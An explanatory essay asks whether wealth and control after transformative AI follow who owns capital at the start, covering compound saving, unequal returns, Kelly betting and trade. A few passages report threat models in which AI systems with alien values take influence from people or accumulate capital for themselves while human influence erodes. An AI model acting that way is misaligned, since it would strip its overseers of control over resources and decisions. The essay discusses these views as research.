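# Whether wealth and control after transformative AI follow initial capital ownership

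## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

People get income mainly by working or by owning something that produces it. If machines did nearly all productive work, most income would come from ownership, so who owns what would matter even more than it does now. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how that would turn out. Some expect the people who own the most when the change comes to keep owning most of everything. Others expect trade to change who owns what, or expect present owners to lose their position altogether.

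Two neighbours, Maria and Daniel, each live on $60,000 a year. Maria earns all of hers in wages, keeping the books for a building firm. Daniel has no job but owns $1.5 million of shares, which pay him 4% a year. If machines become able to do every paid job, and a machine can do Maria's for $2,000 a year, no employer has a reason to pay her more than that for the same work, so she takes the cut or loses the job. Daniel probably does better than before, because the firms he owns shares in used to pay bookkeepers, drivers and engineers, and now pay much less for machines. Competition will pass some of the saving on to customers as lower prices, which helps both neighbours, but whatever remains as profit belongs to shareholders. The neighbours' incomes, which were equal before the change, now differ because Daniel already owned shares and Maria did not.

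### Full automation, capital and the starting position

AI with economic effects on this scale is usually called transformative AI. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, written for a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk, defines it as AI that sets off a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser found that most people who hear this definition imagine a much smaller change, so the post charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution is far larger than those that came with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. In an earlier post from the same organisation, *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky meant the term to be broader than "artificial general intelligence"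 or "superintelligence". An economy could therefore go through a change of this size and still need people for some of its work.

Full automation is a stronger condition. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses the phrase for a world in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Human athletes and musicians could still perform in such a world. But automation would not be full if audiences didn't accept the machine-made alternative as a fair replacement, and instead shifted more and more of their spending to human performances as machine ones became plentiful. People might still work, and Trammell allows that their wages might even be very high, but production would no longer depend on them. Maria's pay cut could therefore happen under full automation, but the definition doesn't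 guarantee it.

Capital here means everything productive other than human labour. It includes the chair and scissors in a barber's shop and, across the economy, machines, buildings, software, land and claims on firms, such as Daniel's shares. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. According to Trammell, it has mostly moved between 20 and 40 percent in developed countries. How far it would rise after transformative AI depends mainly on how easily capital replaces labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

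A little arithmetic shows why the capital share matters so much. If everyone earns the same return on what they own, then a person's or group's share of all income is

(1 − *a*) × their share of all wages + *a* × their share of all capital,

where *a* is the capital share. Imagine a group that earns 30% of all wages and owns 1% of all capital. When the capital share is 35%, the group receives about 20% of total income. When the capital share is 100%, it receives 1%. The wage term has dropped out, and the distribution of income has become a copy of the distribution of ownership.

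That is why so much of the debate is about the initial allocation, or who owns what when the transition to full automation begins. The phrase also refers to how something unowned, such as an asteroid, gets its first owner. Ownership in the United States is very uneven. Trammell reports that about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. As of 2023, the wealthiest 1% of households held 54% of American-owned public stock, the next 9% held 39%, and the bottom half held 1%.

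The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all Americans ktheir wealth in the same index fund, a capital share of 100% would raise the income coefficient to roughly 0.75. But rich and poor Americans own different assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of the country is real estate, typically the family home, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots, chips or energy. Trammell expects public stock to gain much more from automation, and the coefficient for public stock is probably well over 0.9.

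A wealth share is the fraction of all wealth that one owner or group holds. When people ask whether early owners will "keep" the world, they are asking about wealth shares.

### Owning a thing and deciding what happens to it

Lawyers and philosophers often treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights that usually go together but don't have to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes the ordinary title to a physical object as a liberty to use it, a right to keep others away from it, a power to let others in, and a power to transfer all of these by gift, sale or legacy. A longer list by the legal scholar A. M. Honoré, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* reproduces, has eleven items. Two of the additions matter a great deal here, and a person can hold either without the other: the right to manage a thing, which means deciding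 who may use it and how, and the right to the income from it.

A large company divides the rights of ownership among different people. Suppose Daniel has $5,000 in shares of a carmaker. He collects dividends, can sell his shares, and can vote at the annual meeting, though his votes won't change the outcome. He can't walk into the plant, borrow a car from the line, or make the plant switch to tractors, because the plant legally belongs to the company. The chief executive may own no shares, yet she decides what the plant makes, whom it hires and, with the board's consent, whether it closes. She has no right to keep the profits or sell the plant for her own benefit, and the board can dismiss her. Daniel therefore has the rights to income and sale, while she has most of the rights to use, exclusion and management.

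Control is the power to decide how a resource is used, and legal ownership is only one way of getting it. Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, uses a stricter definition, under which certain values control a resource when someone is using it to serve those values. By that definition, Daniel controls his dividends because he can spend them on whatever he cares about, but he has almost no control over the plant. Control varies in kind as well as amount. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that firms can issue voting or non-voting shares, and that a company could give its small shareholders a veto over certain policy changes without giving them any power to direct policy.

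Some philosophers reject the bundle account. One group thinks that property is fundamentally a relation between a person and a thing, and that dividing it into separate rights hides its importance for a free society. Those who look for a core of ownership usually choose the right to exclude, though others prefer the owner's power to set the agenda for a resource. Daniel hardly owns any of the carmaker if ownership is essentially agenda-setting, but he owns his full fraction if it is mainly a claim on income. We don't need to settle the dispute here, because nobody in it denies that one person may draw the income from a thing while another runs it.

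Jennifer, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is at the opposite extreme from Daniel. She is the sole owner of a steel factory and has every right in the bundle. She may close the factory for her own reasons, however badly that hurts her employees and the town. If the workers occupy the building to keep it running, she can call the police, who will clear it at public expense. So even the fullest private control depends on a state that is willing and able to enforce it.

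### Growing richer while owning less of the world

Suppose Daniel's fortune grows by 20% a year for thirty years, while the world's total wealth grows by 40% a year. He ends up with about $356 million, roughly 237 times what he started with. But the world ends up about 24,000 times as rich, so his share of its wealth falls to about a hundredth of what it was. To keep his share, his fortune would have had to grow as fast as the total.

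Absolute wealth is what a person can buy, and relative wealth is the share of all wealth that the person owns. People often confuse the two. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), thinks almost everyone might live in great abundance while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that everyone's capital will grow at the same rate, so all owners will become enormously richer but the distribution of wealth will hardly change. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series about AI replacing labour, describes its best case as a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world.

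Whether absolute or relative wealth matters more depends on what a person wants. Food, medicine and comfort depend on absolute wealth, so someone who cares only about those could see their share of total wealth collapse without much regret. Relative wealth determines who gets goods whose supply doesn't grow with the economy. Trammell's example is the most beautiful beach in the world, whose price the very rich would bid up among themselves. Influence often depends on relative wealth too, since a shareholder's voting power depends on the fraction of the shares they hold, not on what those shares are worth.

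### Three questions and three answers

Whether wealth and control after transformative AI follow initial ownership is therefore at least two questions. The first is whether wealth shares persist, so that people who hold 1% of everything at the start, or their heirs, still hold about 1% much later. The second is whether ownership still brings control, or whether owners end up like Daniel, with an income and no say. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists income distribution and decision-making power separately among nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. Either wealth or control could last without the other. A family could keep its fraction of the world's shares for centuries while human or AI managers made every important decision, and a founder with only a small stake could keep control through special voting stock.

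The remaining question is whether people can protect preferences they share when private owners hold everything and trade it freely. Suppose two billion people want a rainforest to stand, but its owner can make more money by clearing it. Together they might easily outbid the loggers. But each person gets the standing forest if the others pay, so each has a reason to keep their own money. The same problem affects moral public goods generally, which are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for them. A system of private property has no built-in remedy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once resources are first assigned to owners, nobody in such a system is responsible for monitoring their overall distribution, and any concern about it has to be addressed separately, through public policy.

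Societies mix private ownership with other arrangements. Under common property, any member may use a resource, as with a public park. Under collective property, the community decides together how to use it, as with a military base. Private property can also be subject to a collective decision, as when a zoning rule forbids the owner of a historic building to replace it with a skyscraper. How much of this mixing would survive in an automated economy is a separate question from who is rich. The forest could still be lost even if wealth shares held steady for a thousand years and owners kept full control of their property.

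On the fate of the holdings themselves, there are three main views:

- Early owners keep and enlarge their share. Trammell argues that without strong redistribution nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, and more exactly to the ones among them who saved and invested most single-mindedly.
- Markets rearrange the holdings. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that trade moves resources to whoever values them most highly, whoever had them first.
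- Present owners lose their place. Millidge expects new kinds of capital, and AI systems that build up capital of their own, to outgrow whatever people own today.

### What most of the argument takes for granted

Nearly all of this reasoning is conditional. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that they asked the economists at their 2025 conference to assume the technology exists and work out what follows. Trammell likewise makes no claim about when it will arrive. Such an argument can be valid and still describe a world that never comes about, if one of its assumptions fails.

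The answer depends mostly on two assumptions. One is that property rights survive, so that courts still recognise Daniel's shares and somebody still answers when Jennifer calls the police. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that as AI takes over human labour and thinking, people may lose influence over the economy and the state even without a sudden seizure of power, because voting and consumer choice become weaker checks. If the state stops responding to property owners, their legal titles are worth little, because they rely on the state to enforce them.

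The other assumption is that AI systems do what some human principal wants. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Christiano thinks it plausible, "though very far from certain", that machine intelligence will fix the distribution of influence in place, but he also warns that a large part of that influence may first pass to machines with alien values. The distribution might then still be very stable, but it would no longer be a distribution among people. Less has to go wrong in Millidge's argument. He supposes peace, capitalism and the rule of law, with all capital in human hands at the start. Humanity's share still dwindles in his account, because independent AI systems trade for themselves and keep part of what they earn.

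## The view that early owners keep and enlarge their share

The case for persistence starts from compound growth. Owners can reinvest the income from their wealth, and those who start with more have more to reinvest. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, builds a deliberately naive model in which today's resources produce most of tomorrow's, and whoever controls today's resources will by default control tomorrow's. The model tracks the share of resources held by different values rather than different people, because one person can have conflicting aims. Some values give most weight to the future, which favours investing, while others favour spending now. The share held by values that favour spending shrinks every year until very patient values hold nearly everything, after which the shares stay constant. A windfall of 1% of everything might then still be 1%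 many centuries later.

History looks nothing like this. Christiano thinks the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the present, and no group of patient investors has saved its way to owning the world. The explanation is that the most valuable resources have always been people, and nobody can own the next generation or decide what it will want. This gets in an owner's way in four ways:

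- Children don't copy their parents' values, so a value that 1% of people hold now may have far more or far fewer supporters later.
- Most income goes to wages, so someone with 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of its income.
- Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes.
- Owners die, and their successors want slightly different things.

Other people's saving from wages can by itself shrink an owner's share of capital. Suppose everyone saves the same fraction of their income, capital earns 30% of all income, and an owner has 1% of all capital but no job. The owner gets 0.3% of income and so adds 0.3% of the new capital. By the time the world's capital has doubled, the owner's share is about 0.62%, and after ten doublings it is less than 0.01%. To keep a 1% share, the owner would have to save more than three times as large a fraction of income as everyone else. If all income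 came from capital, the owner could keep that share by saving at the same rate as everyone else.

Christiano expects machine intelligence to reverse all four. Someone with 1% of the world's resources would own about 1% of its machine workers, and so collect about 1% of what machine workers earn. Eventually, owners could probably choose what their machines value. A machine manager could share its predecessor's values exactly, and copies of it could run the estate indefinitely. As for taxes, Christiano suggests that machines able to argue as persuasively as people may win political representation in at least some states. An owner's machines would then help protect the owner's values from redistribution.

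These claims aren't equally strong. The claim about income follows arithmetically once human wages are negligible. Two of the others require people to reliably give machines lasting values, which nobody yet knows how to do. The political claim is the most speculative, since a state could deny machines the vote and still tax their owners.

Christiano also considers the objection that chance scatters wealth, because strangers often profit from what an owner creates. In an automated economy, though, those profits usually go to the owners of machines. Someone with 1% of everything would own about 1% of the machines, so on average they would gain as much by chance as they lost.

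### Four conditions for a stable distribution

Trammell reaches a similar conclusion by building on the work of the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth inequality keeps growing unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock, such as a war or a wasteful heir, interrupts it. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital used to raise wages and lower returns, which limited inequality. But in Trammell's view, the argument would hold in an automated future if capital could replace labour easily enough to stop this from happening.

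If everyone paid the same tax rate after full automation, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, every fortune would grow at the same rate and inequality would stay at its existing level. Trammell uses an income Gini coefficient of 0.95 as an illustration. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

That is the mild version. Trammell grants the first two conditions for the sake of argument and expects the other two to fail, because some people will save more than others and the rich will earn better returns. Inequality would then keep rising. In the end, nearly everything would belong to the people who

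- start out richest,
- are the most patient, or save as if they were,
- take the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, and
- are most willing and able to commit themselves to all this.

Only the first item is about initial ownership, so Trammell's forecast differs from the one Astral Codex Ten describes, in which everyone gets equally good AI investment advice and wealth shares stay roughly the same.

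### How unequal the start would be

Trammell originally put the Gini coefficient for American wealth at 0.83, but lowered it to 0.75 after the bank UBS took down the report the higher figure was based on.

Trammell's stock figures need updating. In March 2024 the Federal Reserve corrected an error that affected the stock data in its *Distributional Financial Accounts*, the quarterly estimates of who owns what. In the corrected series, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, the top 1% held about 49% throughout 2023, so Trammell's figure of 54% probably predates the correction.

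*Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (International Business Times, 2026) puts the top 1%'s share at 50.9% and the bottom half's at 0.6% for the second quarter of 2026. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) puts the top tenth's share at 88%, which leaves about 37% for the 9% of households just below the top 1%. The 40% of households between the middle and the top tenth hold 11%, nearly twice the 6% in Trammell's essay.

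If everyone within each of these four groups owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.88, compared with 0.90 on Trammell's numbers. Since people within each group own very different amounts, the true figure must be higher, and Trammell's "over 0.9" is still likely. But these data include shares in corporations that aren't publicly traded, and they leave out stock in retirement accounts. When Liverance counts retirement accounts too, the top tenth's share falls to about 82%.

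According to the Federal Reserve, the top 1% held 42.7% of this stock in 1989 and 52.4% in the third quarter of 2019, but their share had fallen to 48.8% three years later. Their share of all household wealth is now the highest since the data began in 1989. The financial journalist David Beren puts the bottom half's share at 2.3% in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise mainly to three years of stock market gains.

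By contrast, the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that income inequality fell slightly between those two surveys. Wealth inequality and income inequality can move in opposite directions as long as most people live on wages.

These series show how much the top 1% owns each year, but they don't follow particular families, and the households in the top 1% change. They are good evidence about who would own the most at the start if full automation came soon, but almost no evidence about whether those people would still own the most later.

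### Saving, and the ratio of two fortunes

Take two groups who live entirely on income from capital. The first earns a return of *r*₁ and saves a fraction *s*₁ of it, so its wealth grows each year by a factor of 1 + *s*₁*r*₁. The same goes for the second group, with *r*₂ and *s*₂. Each year, then, the ratio of the first group's wealth to the second's changes by a factor of

(1 + *s*₁*r*₁) / (1 + *s*₂*r*₂).

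If this equals 1, the shares stay constant. If it stays above 1, the first group ends up with almost everything, however little it started with.

Suppose both groups earn 20% a year on their wealth, but the first saves 90% of that income and the second saves 60%. The ratio of the first group's wealth to the second's then grows each year by a factor of 1.18/1.12, or about 1.054. If the first group starts with 10% of all wealth, it catches up with the second in about 42 years and owns 90% after about 84. Over those 84 years the second group's wealth grows more than 13,000-fold, while its share falls from 90% to 10%.

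A head start matters less than one might expect. With the same returns and saving rates, a saver who begins with a thousandth of a rival's fortune catches up in about 132 years. Catching up is this quick because returns are high. If returns were 5% a year instead of 20%, the group that starts with 10% of all wealth would need about 152 years to reach half.

Historically, the rich have saved more than others. Piketty's explanation is that they need less of their income for basic needs, but Trammell doubts that this is the main reason, since saving keeps rising with income far above the level where basic needs matter. Trammell's argument doesn't depend on why the rich save more. As long as some people persistently save more than others, they will eventually be among the richest.

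A thrifty person with a modest fortune could therefore overtake a billionaire who spends freely, but someone with no capital could not, because zero multiplied by any growth factor is still zero. If Maria, the bookkeeper, arrives at full automation with no savings and loses her wages, patience won't help her unless someone gives her something to save. Even a small payment might be enough. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical basic income of $50,000 in a period when investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Anyone who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later, while neighbours who spent it all would have only their $50,000 basic income. By the same reasoning, people alive early, even those who started with very little, would end up vastly richer than people born centuries later.

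The economist Robert Becker proved a related result in 1980, in a standard model of an economy that still needs workers. Households in the model differ in patience and can't borrow against their future wages. Suppose the most patient household is content to keep its wealth steady when capital pays 3%, while the others need 5%. If capital pays 4%, the patient household saves and the others spend down their wealth. As capital builds up, its return falls, because extra machines add less output when the number of workers is fixed. The economy settles only when the return reaches 3%, and by then the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

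Under full automation, the return on capital in Becker's model would no longer have to fall, so less patient households could keep getting richer even as their share of wealth shrank towards zero. But a household that spent all its capital would have no wages to live on.

### Keeping heirs patient

The households in Becker's model live forever and never become less patient. Real families have heirs, some of whom spend the money, and until now the young have been able to save from their wages. Trammell expects full automation to make this impossible. A child's eventual wealth would then depend on how much the parents had per child and what fraction they passed on. If people lived much longer and kept their money until they died, heirs might be many times richer in the last few decades of their own lives than before.

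Large families also break up fortunes. If a tycoon has four children who each have four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth. Astral Codex Ten says that artificial wombs and robot nannies might let some rich people have thousands of children, but that this probably wouldn't change much, since other rich people would keep their fortunes whole. Splitting an inheritance also leaves the family's combined share unchanged, so no one outside the family gets richer.

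Spending is a bigger threat. Trammell says that a family that splurges its fortune in an automated world could essentially never recover. That is true if it spends everything. If it spends half and then saves all its income while its rivals save 95% of theirs, it would take about 83 years at a 20% return to regain its old position relative to them. If its rivals also saved everything, it could never do so.

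Families who care about their position therefore have a strong reason to limit their heirs' spending. Trusts already let people leave money to descendants without allowing them to spend it quickly, and Trammell expects trusts to become more common. AI might make these limits stricter, since it may be easier to bind an AI agent than a person to a policy.

Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. That is all of a foundation's income if its assets earn 5%, but only a quarter of it if they earn 20%. A foundation that reinvested the other three quarters would outgrow the group in the earlier example that saves 60%.

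But all these devices depend on the law. One to two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished the fee tail, an older device that kept land in a family by preventing heirs from selling it. An AI trustee might keep to a long-term plan indefinitely, but a legislature could still dissolve the trust.

### Better returns for the rich

Trammell also expects the condition of equal returns to fail. Some investments have fixed costs, which matter less to a large investor. If it costs $1 million to investigate a private company properly, that is 0.1% of a $1 billion fund and 10% of a $10 million one. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. His explanation is that bigger funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments.

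Even a small advantage in returns compounds. If two groups each start with half of all wealth and save 80% of their income, but one earns an annual return of 20% and the other 18%, the first will own 90% of all wealth after about 158 years.

Trammell's main example is young companies. Much of each year's growth comes from small firms that expand very fast, often by taking customers from older ones. Most are private at that stage, so the gains go to founders, early employees and a few large investors. This makes a few people very rich, but they aren't all people who already had the largest fortunes. If AI did the founders' work, the AI's owners would collect the founders' share, and this source of new fortunes would disappear.

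Private companies' share of American corporate capital has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in things like unpublished technology, which outsiders find hard to price and the firm may not want to reveal. Trammell adds that if a few people had nearly all the money, companies would have little reason to pay for a stock market listing to raise the little that everyone else had.

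The public is not completely shut out of investing in AI companies. In December 2025, Trammell could point out that the sultan of Oman was able to buy a direct stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while an ordinary American retirement account was not. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, whose shares trade publicly. International Business Times reported a fall in SpaceX's stock in an October 2026 headline. Investors could already buy shares in Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Nvidia, and in another headline the same outlet described "AI giants" as dominating profit growth among America's largest listed companies.

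The weaker claim that early investors keep the gains made before a company lists its shares may still be true. Listing lets the public buy into the company's future growth, but at a price that reflects the growth that has already happened. To find out how much this matters, someone would have to compare AI companies' returns before and after listing, and SpaceX alone is not enough evidence.

Many people also miss out because they own no stock of any kind, which was true of 42% of Americans in 2022, according to Trammell. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that only 19.0% of families owned individual shares in 2025, though more hold stock through funds and retirement accounts. More public listings would help small investors but not people without savings.

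Trammell accepts that the barrier is only partial. Microsoft's shareholders own part of OpenAI indirectly, and banks lend ordinary people's deposits to private firms. AI could also make it cheaper to value companies or to pool small savings. The gap in returns might therefore shrink, though Trammell thinks it is unlikely to disappear and doesn't expect the poor ever to earn higher returns than the rich. Even if the gap did disappear, differences in saving would still make wealth more unequal.

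### Risk, luck and the Kelly rule

Real investments are risky, unlike the certain returns considered so far, and how much risk an owner takes affects how fast their wealth grows. The Kelly rule gives the amount of risk that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which in practice means the fastest typical growth over a long series of bets.

If a bet doubles your stake 60% of the time and loses it the other 40%, the rule is to stake the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or 20% of your wealth. A win then multiplies your wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. After 100 rounds with 60 wins and 40 losses, you have about 7.5 times what you started with, or growth of about 2% a round. If you stake half your wealth each time, the same wins and losses leave you with about 3% of your money, a loss of more than 3% a round, even though every bet was in your favour. Staking only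 5% is safe, but your wealth grows by only about 0.9% a round.

The average wealth of people who stake half grows by 10% a round, compared with 4% for those who follow the rule. But after many rounds, that higher average comes almost entirely from a few extremely lucky people, and nearly everyone else who staked half has lost almost everything.

Trammell applies this to the whole world. If everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, and at least some people follow something close to the Kelly rule, the probability that those people own at least 99% of the world approaches certainty over time. The same is true of any other fraction short of the whole. This doesn't make the rule the right way to invest, because someone who hates losing money may sensibly take less risk and accept a smaller share.

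The result also doesn't determine which of the Kelly investors will end up rich. Suppose two of them are equally wealthy and equally patient, and each follows the same rule to bet on a separate coin with a 60% chance of winning. After 100 rounds, one has won 65 times and the other 55, both ordinary results. Through luck alone, the first now has about 57 times their starting wealth, while the second has slightly less than they started with.

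Owners can avoid much of this by spreading their money across many investments. If both investors put everything into the same fund, luck couldn't change their relative wealth. Christiano's answer about lucky strangers works for the same reason, but only for someone who owns a share of everything, not for a founder whose whole fortune is in one company.

Trammell advises anyone who cares about their future share and isn't already among the richest to take unusually large risks. They will probably lose everything, but Trammell sees no other way for them to catch up. The earlier arithmetic suggests that extreme thrift could also work if the rich were careless savers, though it could take a century or more. Either way, some of the eventual owners would be outsiders who got lucky or saved harder, and many of the initial rich, or their heirs, would no longer be among the owners.

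### Countries that start with little capital

The same reasoning applies to countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because importing modern machines and methods made their many low-productivity workers much more productive. Trammell expects this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can replace the workers. Income per person would then stay roughly proportional to each country's initial capital per person, so a country that started with a tenth as much capital per person as another would have about a tenth of its income per person.

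That assumes countries save at similar rates and earn similar returns. If the poorer country saved 90% of its income and the richer one 60%, and both earned 20% a year on their capital with steady populations, even a tenfold gap would close in about 44 years. The poorer country would find that saving rate hard to sustain, because it has less left over after feeding and housing its people.

Natural resources could help a few places. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there, not the local workforce. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, so the poorest countries would get no more than that from them even if they owned all of the world's resources. Foreigners also own some of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

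## The view that markets rearrange the initial holdings

Christiano and Trammell treat a fortune as a quantity that stays with its owner and grows quickly or slowly. Goldstein and Salib think that forecasts in which early owners become a permanent oligarchy leave out trade. Owners sell things to people who have better uses for them, so after a century of trade, the distribution of ownership may look nothing like the original one.

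People who hold this view are mainly answering a worry about space. The philosopher MacAskill (2025) warns in *Better Futures* that if whoever arrives first can keep the resources outside our solar system, a tiny number of owners might control nearly everything humanity will ever have. He calls this "seizers keepers" outcome reasonably likely in *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

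Suppose a mining company reaches the asteroids first and claims most of their platinum. By Goldstein and Salib's reasoning, it still has no monopoly on ideas for using platinum. An outsider who finds a much more valuable use can buy some of the metal and keep part of the gain. If the company holds out for a better offer, the high price gives other people a reason to invent a substitute, which could make the hoard nearly worthless. If the company becomes powerful enough to shut out rivals, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil. In an interview, Goldstein and Salib also doubt that anyone could monopolise solar energy in space, because others could add to the supply by launching more collectors.

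Some proponents of this view would even accept first-come claims, as long as the holdings are clear, individual and medium-sized. Common ownership weakens the incentive to put a resource to good use. Dividing the resource among everyone alive would force a buyer to make a huge number of deals, and a few holdouts could block the whole purchase.

Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw early industry pushing wages down and concentrating capital and power, and predicted a crisis by projecting those trends forward. Instead, wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, inequality is lower and political power is more widely spread. Goldstein and Salib think Marx failed to work out how markets and governments would respond. Nobody then could have foreseen that people who would have mined coal in the nineteenth century might work as ultrasound technicians in the twentieth.

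The comparison is a good reason to distrust simple projections, but weaker evidence that trade will rearrange the initial holdings. Goldstein and Salib themselves credit markets with the growth, and democratic government with the welfare state that helped people whom growth would have left behind. Workers in Marx's day also owned their labour, which became more valuable. Full automation could take that advantage away, which is why Trammell finds runaway inequality more likely in an automated future than in the past.

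### What the welfare theorems establish

Goldstein and Salib base much of their case on the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. The first applies when there is a market for everything, everyone knows what they are buying, nobody is big enough to set prices, and no deal affects outsiders. Under these conditions, once people finish trading, nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. Economists call this Pareto efficiency, and it is compatible with extreme inequality. If one person owns every galaxy but one and wants to keep them all, that is efficient, because taking any of them away would make her worse off.

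The second theorem is that, under some further conditions, trade can lead to any efficient outcome if people start with the right holdings. A government that wants more equality could therefore redistribute wealth at the start and leave the rest to the market. Goldstein and Salib conclude that even a perfect AI planner couldn't allocate goods better than a well-functioning market, except perhaps by having lower running costs. But different initial holdings generally lead to different outcomes, all of them efficient, and trade doesn't favour the more equal ones.

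Goldstein and Salib claim that resources go to whoever values them most, regardless of who had them first. In a market, valuing something most means being willing to pay the most, which depends partly on wealth. Suppose Maria would spend her entire savings of $10,000 on a plot of land by the sea, and a billionaire would pay $20,000 for it on a whim. The billionaire gets the plot. If they had started with each other's fortunes, Maria might have got it. The claim works better for a machine that firms buy to make a profit, because the profit doesn't depend on how rich the firm's owners are.

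Goldstein and Salib accept that an outcome can be efficient in money terms and still bad for people's welfare, since an extra dollar matters less to the rich. Their remedy is taxes and transfers. They also cite Shahidi and colleagues' suggestion that if AI made bargaining almost free, allocation would largely become a question of who starts with what.

### Trade exchanges things of equal value

Let *w* be the list of assets someone holds before trading, *x* the list afterwards, and *p* the list of prices. If she trades at market prices, consumes nothing and gives nothing away, then

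*p* · *x* = *p* · *w*,

where the dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up the results. Whatever she ends up with is worth exactly what she started with.

Suppose land costs 2 a unit, computer chips cost 5, and a landowner has 50 units of land, worth 100. She sells 40 of them for 80 and buys 16 chips. She now has 20 in land and 80 in chips, still 100 in total. The trade has cut her share of the world's land by four-fifths without changing her share of its wealth.

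Trade can therefore change who owns every asset without changing anyone's share of wealth. Both sides still benefit because each gets something they prefer, but neither becomes richer at market prices.

Trade changes who controls what. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. Museums and sentimental owners might refuse to sell, but the collector could probably buy most of the coins with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth. In the same way, a group with 1% of all wealth can choose which 1% of the world to own, but it can't increase its share to 2% by trading at fair prices.

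Markets can rearrange the initial holdings when prices are unfair. A monopolist gains wealth at its customers' expense by overcharging them, and someone who sells an asset without knowing its value loses wealth to the buyer. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, a 2026 forum post, gives the example of ordinary Russians who received shares in state companies after the Soviet collapse and mostly sold them cheaply, so that within a decade a few people had control. In this case, the market made the initial holdings more concentrated.

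Antitrust law can stop a monopolist from overcharging, but it doesn't redistribute its owners' existing wealth. When a government splits a company into five, its shareholders normally own all five pieces. They lose the profits that came from the lack of competition and keep the rest.

### When one kind of asset soars

Price changes can shift wealth shares without any trade. Suppose two people, A and B, own all the world's land and all the equity in AI companies, and each unit of either asset costs 1. Then the price of AI equity rises to 20, while land stays at 1.

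| Owner | Land | AI equity | Wealth before | Wealth after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 100 | 290 | 50% | 14% |
| B | 10 | 90 | 100 | 1,810 | 50% | 86% |

A is almost three times as rich as before, but A's share of all wealth has fallen from half to about a seventh. Someone who started with only 15 units of AI equity, less than a sixth of what A had, would now have 300, more than A. The type of capital people hold at the start can therefore matter more than the amount.

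Trading after the price rise doesn't help A, whose 90 units of land now buy only 4.5 units of equity. If A had instead swapped 40 units of land for 40 of equity while both cost 1, each owner would have held half of everything, and A's share would have stayed at 50%. But B would have agreed to that price only if B didn't expect the rise either. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, economists who consider all markets together have to explain prices and people's budgets rather than take them as given. Good news about AI raises the price as soon as investors believe it, so the gain goes to those who already own the shares.

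This weakens the simplest version of the persistence view, in which everyone who starts rich stays equally rich relative to everyone else. But initial ownership still matters, since B's gain comes entirely from what B owned before the price rose. AI equity also might not be the asset that gains most. If competition wiped out AI companies' profits and land became the main bottleneck, the price of land might rise twentyfold instead, and A would end up with 86%. Here too, owners can protect their share by spreading their wealth across all assets, to the extent that all of them are for sale.

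Goldstein and Salib's point about substitutes is also about prices. Suppose an owner's platinum makes up 10% of the world's wealth, and then someone invents a substitute that cuts the price of platinum by 90%. If nothing else changes, the owner's share falls to about 1.1%. An early fortune can shrink relative to others in this way, and hoarding makes that more likely.

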